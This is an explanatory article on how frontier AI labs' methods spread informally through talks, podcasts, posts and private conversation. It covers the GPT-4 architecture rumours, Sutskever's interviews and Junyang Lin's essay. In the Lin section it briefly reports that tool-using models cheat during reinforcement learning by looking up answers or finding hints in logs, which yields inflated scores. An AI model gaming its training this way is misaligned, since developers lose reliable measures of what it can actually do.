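# Informal disclosure of frontier AI methods through talks, podcasts, social media and private conversation

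## What counts as informal disclosure, and what do AI labs have to disclose?

Informal disclosure is the sharing of technical information outside papers, technical reports and released code or model files. In artificial intelligence (AI), it happens when researchers at frontier labs give talks, appear on podcasts, post on social media or chat with friends who work for competitors, with or without their employer's approval. Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the best current capability; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs publish less about their methods than they once did, but their staff still discuss them. A follower, meaning a developer trying to match a capability another lab has already shown, may learn informally what the papers leave out.

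How much other developers learn from informal disclosure affects a lab's lead, the time before the next developer reaches the same capability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful systems safe, and that a lead of one or two months would leave none. He was writing about the United States and China, and the figures are his own judgement, but the reasoning applies to any two developers. A careful lab can hold a capability back or test it for longer, but less careful developers may still get it if the know-how has already spread. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, notes that experts disagree sharply on whether it is better to spread such know-how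 broadly or to control it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers in stages.

In pretraining, developers split an enormous collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages because they help it predict the next token. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

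Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Developers often also ask people to compare pairs of answers. They use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. The preference step just described is one form of it. In another, the model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to work through a problem in writing before answering. This text is the model's chain of thought, and the industry calls models that produce it reasoning models.

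AI development depends on compute, the computing power that labs use for large training runs and for the many smaller experiments that come before them. A developer with less compute can take a shortcut through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

### Where the secrets sit

This outline is public knowledge. The secrets lie in the choices that a lab makes within it.

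A model's architecture is the arrangement of its computations, such as whether every parameter helps process every token or a routing step sends each token to a few specialised parts. Labs guard it closely. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the internal design of OpenAI's models as one of the company's best-kept secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its systems broadly like that of its own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain architecture details from what it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

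Labs also keep details of their data secret, including which texts go into pretraining and in what proportions, how they clean those texts, and which tasks they collect for RL. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, observes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that even developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't disclose their data mixes. He doubts that the mixes matter much.

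The training recipe covers the order of the stages, the exact method for scoring the model, the many numerical settings (such as how much to adjust the weights at each step) and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together.

Scale means the size of the model and the amounts of text and compute that go into each stage. A finding about scale can be as valuable as a method. In 2022 DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which showed that, for a given compute budget, developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew this, according to Shlegeris, who does not say how he learned it.

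Labs also know about their failed experiments, which papers seldom report. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up RL on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A competitor without that knowledge has to repeat the failed experiments itself.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or finding that gives better models for the same compute. Estimates of the value of these secrets differ widely. Aschenbrenner expected them to be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger. Shlegeris doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. But he acknowledges that many open-weight models were probably trained on the outputs of closed models, which makes their developers' own methods look better than they are.

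Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much developers' secret techniques contribute to model performance. They took 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression divides the differences in score among compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each model. The developer's identity accounted for 14 to 18 per cent of the differences. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance, so secrets play a small part in determining who leads. Secrets matter more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell about fiftyfold over the period, and company-specific and shared techniques contributed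 about equally to the reduction. A follower wants a capability that another developer already has, preferably for less money, so it may have more use for a secret than the leader does.

These figures are limited as evidence about informal disclosure for two reasons. First, the regression counts a secret that gets out and is adopted by everyone within a few months as shared progress, so it can't show how much of that progress began inside one lab. Second, the strongest model in the data, GPT-4.5, is not a reasoning model, so the estimates provide little information about secrets in the newer kind of RL.

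### Five levels of content

Researchers' remarks can vary widely in how much they reveal. Suppose a lab has trained a model to work through thousand-page legal files without losing track, and someone from the lab talks about it.

| Level of content | Invented remark | What a follower gains |
|---|---|---|
| That something works | "The new model reads a thousand-page file and keeps every detail straight." | A reason to think the effort can succeed |
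| Which direction works | "It came out of the reinforcement learning. The architecture is the old one." | A smaller area to search |
| What failed | "We spent half a year on a separate memory component and dropped it." | A dead end to avoid |
| At what scale | "We saw nothing until RL got as much compute as pretraining." | A budget, and a reason not to give up after a small trial |
| The implementation detail | "We reward the model's notes only if a fresh copy can answer questions from them, and we cap them at 2,000 tokens." | Something to build |

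An existence proof is knowledge that something can be done, but not how, and researchers have long considered it valuable in itself. Hints are partial statements about direction, failure or scale that make some lines of research look more promising than others without giving the method.

Outsiders can learn about some methods from the released product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the concept of a reasoning model is easy to notice once it is on the market, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. A researcher who says that a released model works tells followers almost nothing, but the same remark would be more informative months before the release.

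A remark doesn't need much detail to be valuable. Aschenbrenner retells a case from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite would absorb too many neutrons. Without a published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. That is a strong claim, since the project had other troubles, but the Germans lacked the result of one measurement, which Fermi could have stated in a sentence.

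Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly see no strong correlation in AI between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Participants in their expert workshop said the idea is so compact that it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

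### Tacit knowledge

Implementation detail overlaps with tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully put into words. An engineer who has looked after several large training runs may be able to tell from a graph whether a sudden wobble will pass or whether the team should go back to an earlier saved copy, without being able to write down a rule for it.

A conversation can convey a hint about research direction, but not a recipe with hundreds of settings. The judgement needed to run that recipe is hardly passed on at all unless the person who has it moves too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to somebody with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that execution matters a lot, because models from the same developer can differ more than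 fortyfold in how efficiently they turn compute into a score, although specialised models could account for some of that spread.

The people who could give away a general idea also outnumber those who could explain the details. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key implementation details of a breakthrough, while a larger number need the basic idea. In practice, more people may have access to the details. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in its security programme.

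### Channels, and who approved what

Informal disclosure has four main channels. For a recorded talk, the speaker prepares slides that the employer can check beforehand, and anyone can replay the recording. On a podcast, the researcher answers unrehearsed questions, often for an hour or more. A social media post is short and quick to write, and other people copy it before its author can reconsider. A private conversation usually leaves no record, so nearly all the evidence for it is later testimony, and outsiders know less about this channel than the others. It reaches few people, but they can ask follow-up questions that turn a vague hint into a useful one.

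The same statement can also be a disclosure the employer approved, a careless or deliberate leak, or a rumour from someone other than the person who knew. Shlegeris describes meeting all three in his own work. Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while others occasionally volunteer what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. He often hears the best gossip about one company from friends at another. Researchers can also leak information without bad intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers come from a culture of open discussion and may not recognise which technical details their employer wants to protect.

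Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a piece of information is an approved disclosure, an unapproved slip or a rumour. The Wall Street Journal reports that Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, sent an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, a proposal for keeping chains of thought readable. Balesni says he first removed the company's secrets and got permission to speak with Greenblatt, which would make it an approved disclosure. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", so to outsiders the claim remained a rumour. OpenAI opened a leak investigation and later fired Balesni and two colleagues, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of them says the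 company cited her access to an executive's email. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak, so it is disputed whether an unapproved slip took place.

Along with his denial, Pachocki voiced concern about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. Because he is a chief scientist, a follower could take that concern as a sign that the direction is worth trying.

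### What falls outside

Informal disclosure happens when a person who knows something tells it, on purpose or by accident, to somebody outside the company. Theft is different because someone takes the files themselves. Aschenbrenner cites an indictment that accuses a Google employee of pasting source files into a notes application, converting the notes to PDF and uploading them to a private account. Leaked weights or code are also different, since they give outsiders a finished product or a working part of one. Formal papers and technical reports are a separate channel because they are carefully worded and meant for rivals to read. Distillation requires only access to the other model's outputs, so nobody has to disclose anything.

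Using a hidden listening device also belongs with theft. NDTV reports that in October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, the executives in that room did not knowingly disclose anything to an outsider.

Elicitation is harder to classify. The term comes from intelligence work and means steering a friendly, seemingly innocent conversation so that the other person gives something away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it as an attack because the listener is collecting secrets under a pretence, but the researcher they are talking to is doing what researchers do at any conference dinner. A change of employer is another borderline case. The new employee brings hints, details and tacit knowledge all at once, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not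 recognise that some of what they know is proprietary.

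## What have lab researchers revealed in talks, podcasts and posts?

When lab researchers speak in public, they mostly talk about which kind of training they expect to bring the next gains and which they think is near its limit. They seldom give numbers or methods. The best-known figures disclosed informally, on the design of OpenAI's GPT-4, came from people who worked elsewhere.

### The design of GPT-4

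OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or internal structure. On 20 June George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, appeared on the podcast Latent Space and said he knew some rough numbers. When one of the hosts suggested that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, Hotz replied that it had "220 billion in each head, and then it's an eight-way mixture model". He didn't say where he had got the numbers.

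He was describing a mixture of experts, an architecture that routes each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, whereas an ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter for every token. This lets a model have far more parameters than it uses at once. The larger of the two open-weight gpt-oss models, whose design OpenAI has published, has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token.

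Hotz made the design sound like a stopgap. He said that OpenAI could not usefully build a single model above 220 billion parameters and that longer training was bringing diminishing returns, so it trained eight models instead. He thought companies were secretive when they were "hiding something that's not that cool".

Two people better placed to know supported his account. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's AI work on Bing, had hinted at the same design the day before the podcast, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the widely used PyTorch software, backed the account on the day of the podcast. Alexandra Barr's *Mixture-of-Experts Explained* relays Chintala's suggestion that OpenAI's inner circles knew it well. None of the three men worked at OpenAI.

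In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a longer account, and its details soon leaked onto Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them: about 1.8 trillion parameters across 120 layers, in 16 experts of roughly 111 billion each, with two experts active at a time. Hotz had said eight experts of 220 billion. The totals are almost the same, 1.78 and 1.76 trillion, and the two versions may describe one design, because 16 experts of 111 billion make eight pairs of 222 billion. Hotz had also mentioned "16 inferences", which could be the number of experts, garbled before it reached him.

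SemiAnalysis supported its account by reasoning from GPT-4's speed and price. To write a token, chips must read from memory every weight they use. A dense model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would need two terabytes of reading per token, and SemiAnalysis calculated that even eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not serve such a model to a user at 33 tokens a second. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens, so SemiAnalysis concluded that most of the model must sit idle for any given token. This argument depends on the leaked size of the model. By SemiAnalysis's own estimate, an eight-chip server could handle a dense model of around 300 billion parameters, so speed and price alone couldn't have shown that most of GPT-4 sat idle.

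The next disclosure came from a supplier, the chipmaker Nvidia. In the keynote at its annual conference in March 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters and said that training it had taken several trillion tokens, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024). His slide named only a "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts) of that size, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, then posted on X that 2,000 of the company's new Blackwell chips could train the 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT-4 in 90 days.

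Many people took this as confirmation. Nvidia had supplied OpenAI with hardware since the lab's early days, so Nvidia's staff could well have known. But the 1.8 trillion figure had already been circulating for eight months, and the keynote team could have taken it from public reports. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figure. GPT-4 now looks very likely to have been a mixture of experts, but the number of experts is still unsettled.

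Google had already used the technique publicly in 2021, but competitors now learned that OpenAI, the leading lab, had relied on it for its largest model, and roughly how large that model was. SemiAnalysis, like Hotz, concluded that OpenAI kept the design secret because other companies could replicate it.

### The limits of pretraining, and a bigger budget for RL

By December 2024, Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI, which he co-founded, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He spoke that month at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* reproduces the passage that listeners remembered, which begins "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil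 fuel of AI and said that the field had reached peak data.

He acknowledged that existing data could still take AI further, according to the press report that Low (2024) reposted. The Decoder argued that the comparison with oil is weak in one respect, because copying a file does not use it up. New knowledge to extract from the files may still run short.

In this passage Sutskever gave a judgement about direction and reported no experiment. Everybody in the hall already knew that there was only one internet, but people took his judgement seriously because he had been OpenAI's chief scientist during the years when pretraining produced its largest gains. Listeners couldn't tell whether he had seen a large training run disappoint or was reasoning only from the points on his slide. As a co-founder of SSI, he probably didn't need anyone's approval there to make the remark, though he may still have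 owed OpenAI some confidentiality.

Ilya Sutskever's forecast about pretraining in his NeurIPS talk is hard to check, because "as we know it" leaves room for any later version of pretraining. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. In 2026 Yann Dubois of OpenAI was still discussing larger models and scaling pretraining in The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Anyone who took the NeurIPS talk as advice to stop investing in pretraining would have made a mistake.

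In a May 2025 talk at AI Ascent, a conference held by the venture capital firm Sequoia, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts suggested where extra compute should go if text was running out. According to a Chinese translation of the talk, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), he showed two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. The first shows the model's score on a mathematics benchmark rising with training compute, and the second shows it rising with test-time compute, meaning the compute the model spends while it works on an answer. Roberts said the second chart mattered so much to OpenAI that the company printed it on T-shirts.

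All of that had been public since September 2024, but his remarks about the compute budget were newer. AI Frontier Lectures' *Can Scaling Reinforcement Learning Turn AI Models into Real Thinkers?* summarises them as a plan for a massive increase in compute, aimed at systems that could reason for years, as Einstein did. Much of the increase was to go into RL. SemiAnalysis reprinted one of his slides with the caption "Where the labs want to go", directly after asking what was keeping RL compute from matching and then exceeding pretraining compute. SemiAnalysis said labs were still using little compute for RL compared with pretraining.

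If SemiAnalysis was right about the spending, Roberts announced a change of scale before most of the money had been spent, which gave other developers time to plan for it. He presumably had approval, since he was a current employee speaking at an investor's event from slides that drew on his employer's publication. Other developers would still have had to work out how to spend a large RL budget well, which is the harder problem.

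Six months later, Sutskever gave the claim second-hand support. He told Patel that labs now used more compute for RL than for pretraining, citing "what people say on Twitter". He said this was plausible because in RL the model writes very long attempts at a task and learns relatively little from each one, so RL can absorb a great deal of compute. His statement may not be independent evidence, since some of the posts he had read could have been based on Roberts's slide. But it shows that the head of a well-funded AI company was learning about his rivals' use of compute from social media.

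### Sutskever's refusal

The same interview contains the best-documented case of a researcher declining to answer. Before declining, Sutskever explained in some detail how he understood current RL to work. The model takes up to hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem, a grader scores the final solution, and training applies that one score to every step, so the model learns nothing until the end. A value function, which estimates during the attempt how well it is going, would let the model learn sooner. If the model concluded after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless, training could use that conclusion straight away. He said that value functions did not play a prominent role in current practice, and that he fully expected labs to use them in future, if they weren't doing so already.

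Patel objected that DeepSeek, the Chinese lab behind the open-weight reasoning model R1, had suggested in its paper that such estimates might be hard to learn because the space of possible attempts is so wide. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". Hearing that an experienced researcher thought the difficulty could be overcome might keep a follower from dropping the idea after reading DeepSeek's paper. But Sutskever gave no result to support his view, and he also said that a developer could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

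Patel then asked how developers should change training so that models learn as people do, from little data and without a teacher marking every attempt. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but that, unfortunately, "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them".

He still gave several things away. He said that there was probably a way to do it, and that human beings are the proof that it can be done. He thought the human ability pointed to some principle of machine learning that he had views on. He even named a possible obstacle, which is that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. So listeners learned that a well-informed person believed in a solution, roughly where he was looking for it and what might stop it from working. The method stayed with him. (Patel answered that nobody listened to the podcast anyway.)

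A refusal tells outsiders little if the person refusing is wrong, and people with similar experience disagree. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, appeared on an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast titled *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most tasks). Sutskever, who had also held a senior research post at OpenAI, told Patel that the field was back in an "age of research" and lacked something fundamental about how models generalise, or apply what they have learned to new situations. Someone following both men could not act on both hints.

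### What current staff say in interviews

Interviews with current employees are much more common than refusals like Sutskever's, and they usually contain less technical detail. Hosts know that their guests can say only so much in public. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the firm's Pat Grady acknowledged this before asking how o1 worked.

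Some of these conversations still help a follower decide what to work on. Josh McGrath, who works at OpenAI on post-training (everything that happens to a model after pretraining), spoke to Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025) at the NeurIPS conference that year. In 2023 researchers had debated which algorithm should turn people's preferences into weight updates. McGrath thought the real innovation now lay in the quality of the data, in how far a lab can trust its reward signal, and in getting results from fewer tokens. He described learning from human preferences and learning from automatically checked answers as variants of one method.

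A small team that believed him could save months by checking whether its graders mark correct answers as correct instead of comparing algorithms. His remark leaves out how to build a good grader, which is the laborious part.

The Dubois interview, from the period of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is similar. He discussed how reasoning becomes more efficient when a model searches more as an expert would, backtracks, and abandons bad paths earlier, a direction general enough to fit many different methods. He also explained that the "Pro" version, a product on sale, uses more test-time compute than the standard "Thinking" version, so its answers are slower and more likely to be right. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either man's account of the company's priorities, and both presumably spoke with its approval.

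### Junyang Lin's essay

Junyang Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen family of open-weight models, announced on X on 4 March 2026 that he was stepping down. Three weeks later he posted a long essay there in English about what he thought should follow the first wave of reasoning models. He didn't explain why he had left. NetEase's *林俊旸离职后首发长文* reproduces the full text beside a Chinese translation.

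He wrote that developers had spent the first half of 2025 getting models to think for longer. His main claim was that the next step was "agentic thinking", or thinking in order to act. A model that works this way decides when to stop deliberating and act, which tool to use, and how to change its plan when a step fails. He expected this to replace much of the older style, in which a model writes an ever longer monologue to make up for being unable to interact with the world.

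More unusually, the essay also describes something that went wrong. In early 2025, many people on the Qwen team wanted a single model that could answer simple requests at once, think at length about hard ones, and ideally choose between the two itself. Qwen3, released that spring, combined the two modes, but Lin admits that the team "did not get everything right". He says the problem was the data. Business customers who want thousands of texts rewritten or labelled need short, cheap, correctly formatted answers, while hard problems require a long exploration of alternatives, and a model learns these two behaviours from very different kinds of examples. Unless developers curate the mixture carefully, the combined model is mediocre at both, with bloated thinking and direct answers that are less crisp and cost more. Later in 2025 Qwen released separate models for the two jobs.

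That release was public, so outsiders could already see that the team had changed course, but Lin explained why. He also noted that Anthropic, DeepSeek and the developer of the GLM models had moved towards combined models, so his account is a warning about one cause of failure and doesn't show that the combination can't work.

Another problem he described is that training a model to write code by RL leaves expensive hardware idle. Each program the model writes has to be run against real tests. The chips generating attempts wait for the test results, and the chips doing the training wait for finished attempts. His remedy is to separate the two systems more cleanly. He also warned that a model with tools finds ways to cheat. A model that can search may look up the answers during training, and one that edits code may find hints in the logs or in later versions of the same project. Developers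 would then see superhuman scores from a model that had learned to exploit leaks.

This is closer to implementation than anything in the other cases, but Lin gives no settings or compute figures, and too little detail for a reader to build the system. Much of what he says about rivals comes from their own announcements, and part of his argument repeats Qwen's official blog post from 2025. It is unclear whether Alibaba approved the essay. The passage about the failed merger looks the most trustworthy, because Lin had little to gain from admitting the failure. He presents his forecast about agentic thinking as an opinion.

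Lin also agreed with McGrath on the importance of reliable feedback. He wrote that RL on language models needs feedback that is deterministic, stable and available at scale, which explains why mathematics and code came first. McGrath had put trust in the signal near the top of his list. When researchers at rival companies in two countries stress the same point, a follower can give it more weight, although both may have learned it from the same published papers.

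### Why they speak

The best clue to each speaker's motives is what he was doing at the time. Some were selling products. Huang quoted GPT-4's size in a keynote that launched a new chip. He told his audience that the industry would "need a bigger GPU", so he had a commercial reason to show how large the biggest models had become. Fan's post used the same number to make a performance claim for the product. The number was a secret of OpenAI, a customer, and it's not known whether OpenAI agreed to its use.

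Recruiting is harder to separate from ordinary talk, because a researcher who describes exciting work is also advertising the job. The *Latent Space* hosts asked Hotz whom he wanted to hire for his new computer company. Sutskever spent part of his interview explaining how SSI, which had raised $3 billion, could compete with much richer labs, a question that matters to both job candidates and investors. He argued that those labs use most of their compute to serve customers and divide their researchers among many products, so the gap in compute for research is smaller than it looks. Patel countered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

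Reputation matters most to people between jobs. Lin had resigned without announcing where he was going, and his essay set out a research programme under his own name that any future employer or backer could read. Hotz and Chintala gained standing from knowing how GPT-4 worked when OpenAI would not say. This reward may explain why people with no connection to a secret are so ready to pass it on.

Scientific habit also encourages disclosure. Sutskever gave his talk on pretraining at an academic conference, where speakers expect to share what they think. When he refused to answer Patel, he said "unfortunately", as though he needed to excuse his silence. Hunter Lightman of OpenAI told Sequoia that the company releases its research through products partly to learn how people use it. He was describing a company strategy in the language of science, and a speaker may not separate the two.

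These motives affect what the speakers say, and several of their technical claims suit their businesses. Hotz was about to sell a desktop computer that could train models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and he predicted on the same podcast that the best chatbots would come from small models trained many times over. Huang sells large clusters and said models must grow. Sutskever, who has less compute than his rivals, thinks ideas have become the bottleneck. Roberts worked for a lab with a great deal of compute and described a plan that called for even more. The beliefs may well have come before the business interests. For example, Sutskever could have founded SSI because he thought scaling was running out. But a follower who takes such remarks at face value absorbs the speaker's commercial position along with his expertise.

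Outsiders could partly check some remarks. They could compare the rumours about GPT-4 with its speed and price, and Lin's account with the models Qwen released. They have no comparable way to check Sutskever's unnamed principle or McGrath's ranking of what matters inside OpenAI.

### The cases by level of content

The table places each case at the most detailed level it clearly reached.

| Level of content | Case | Approval | Later confirmation |
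|---|---|---|---|
| That something works | Sutskever declines to describe how models could learn as people do, November 2025 | He runs the company and set his own limit | None |
| Which direction works | Sutskever on the end of pretraining, December 2024 | Probably not needed; he had co-founded SSI | Mixed: spending on RL grew, but labs went on improving pretraining |
| Which direction works | McGrath on data and trustworthy rewards, December 2025 | Presumably OpenAI's | Lin made a similar point in March 2026 |
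| Which direction works | Dubois on more efficient reasoning, 2026 | Presumably OpenAI's | None |
| What failed | Lin on combining two modes in Qwen3, March 2026 | Unclear; he had resigned | Qwen's switch to separate models fits his account |
| At what scale | Roberts on the compute for RL, May 2025 | Presumably OpenAI's | Second-hand, from Sutskever |
| At what scale | Hotz on GPT-4's parameters and experts, June 2023 | None from OpenAI | Nvidia's total agrees; OpenAI has not commented |
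| At what scale | Huang and Fan on GPT-4's parameters, March 2024 | Nvidia's event; OpenAI's consent unknown | OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Implementation detail | No case | – | – |

Implementation detail is the rarest level of disclosure. SemiAnalysis came closest with its layer count and routing scheme for GPT-4, but it is an outside firm, and its account would not be enough to train the model. Accounts of failure are nearly as rare, and the one clear example came from a man who had already resigned. Current staff of the big labs talked about direction. When Roberts did mention scale, he compared one budget with another, and the only absolute figures came from outsiders.

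Eight cases can't show how often each level occurs. The list includes only remarks that journalists, newsletters and translators thought worth repeating, so it could omit a dull-sounding detail mentioned late in a podcast, even if an engineer at a rival company wrote it down.

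## How does know-how pass between rivals' employees in San Francisco?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and their researchers share social circles with those at Google and smaller labs. The evidence about what they tell each other at dinners and house parties comes from a few people in a position to hear it, and from older research on engineers in other industries who helped their competitors.

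### The witnesses

The best-known description comes from Aschenbrenner, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* that nobody needed an espionage operation to get the labs' algorithmic secrets, because it was enough to go to "any SF party" or look through the office windows. He added that rumours and articles "purporting" to describe the labs' advances in detail were going round the city. He had worked at OpenAI, which dismissed him earlier in 2024, so he could probably recognise one of its secrets if he heard it elsewhere. But he was also urging the American government to guard AI research as closely as weapons designs, and evidence of serious leaks strengthened his case. He describes no particular party, names no secret that a rival picked up at one, and leaves open how many of the rumours were true.

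Shlegeris, writing in 2026, makes a more modest claim. He talks to staff at the frontier labs all the time but hears apparent leaks only occasionally. His position is unusual because Redwood builds no competing models, so a researcher might tell him things she would keep from a rival. He also has a mild stake in the answer. He was estimating how much he misses by not working inside a lab, which he put at about two and a half months of advance knowledge, and someone who has chosen to stay outside may prefer a small estimate.

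Shlegeris reports that some companies are good at keeping track of rumours about their competitors. But he has also heard that people at OpenAI, which was secretive about the chain-of-thought training behind o1, wrongly assumed the other companies knew about it. If this hearsay is right, one of the industry's most valuable secrets had not properly reached OpenAI's rivals at about the time Aschenbrenner was writing about parties. Shlegeris adds that, as far as he knows, little information has been common knowledge across the frontier labs without also being public. This suggests that gossip either rarely reaches every lab or soon becomes public once it does.

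Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, worked with the State Department and interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that people worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. His brother Edouard, the firm's head of technology, relayed an insider's story about a lab's security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The brothers found it strange to expect thieves to reveal what they had stolen.

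Interviews at several labs gave the Harrises a wider view than any single employee has. But to protect their sources, they would not say which lab did what, so outsiders cannot check their stories. Their firm, Gladstone, advises governments on the dangers of AI, so it also has something to gain from alarming findings. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views, and Google DeepMind said it took security seriously. The brothers described careless handling of devices and a poor grasp of espionage, but gave no example of a secret being passed on in conversation.

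The design of GPT-4 is still the best evidence that know-how leaks through conversation. Hotz and Chintala, neither of whom worked at OpenAI, described it in public, so someone who knew the design had presumably already talked about it.

### Steel engineers who helped their competitors

In some industries, giving rivals useful information has been an ordinary part of an engineer's job, although it looks disloyal or at best careless. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), first published as an article in 1987, describes how this worked among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in an electric furnace instead of making steel from ore. About 40 companies ran minimills, and many competed directly with their neighbours.

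Von Hippel, an innovation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the four largest companies and six others chosen at random. He and his interviewers questioned plant managers and other managers who knew the manufacturing process, mostly by telephone. All ten companies said they routinely traded proprietary know-how with other firms, some of which were direct rivals. Several trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent their own people to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

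A typical exchange begins when engineers meet at professional conferences and privately note who seems to know what, so that they know whom to call when they later run into trouble. In an aerospace example, an engineer who could not make a part precisely enough from a new composite material phoned somebody he knew at a rival firm, which had already solved the problem by experimenting with moulds and temperatures. The person who takes such a call has to judge whether the answer is vital to his own company and whether the caller is likely to be useful to him one day. The subtlety of the caller's questions helps with the second judgement, because it shows how much the caller knows. If the information is useful but not crucial, the engineer answers, and may go to some trouble to do so, such as running a special simulation on his company's computer. The caller then owes him a favour, which people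 feel as a strong obligation even though nobody keeps accounts.

Managers in the steel industry knew about this and generally approved. They gave broad guidelines and left individual decisions to the engineers, who sometimes got them wrong. One company had found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. For comparison, a ton of ordinary wire rod cost $284 to make in 1981. The company lost its monopoly when its production people explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

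Von Hippel could check who had invented a well-known technique by asking several companies, but he could not check whether they traded know-how as they said. He trusted the accounts because people at ten firms had independently described very similar behaviour in detail.

Von Hippel's interviewees also told him of an exception, Quanex of Houston, which let no visitors into its plant and did not trade know-how. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from minimills, which some interviewees disputed, and that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal. Von Hippel's pilot interviews suggested that other industries varied too. Aerospace firms and makers of waferboard, a wood product like plywood, seemed to trade a great deal, while fabricators of powdered metals and producers of a biological enzyme traded rarely or never.

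### When it pays to tell

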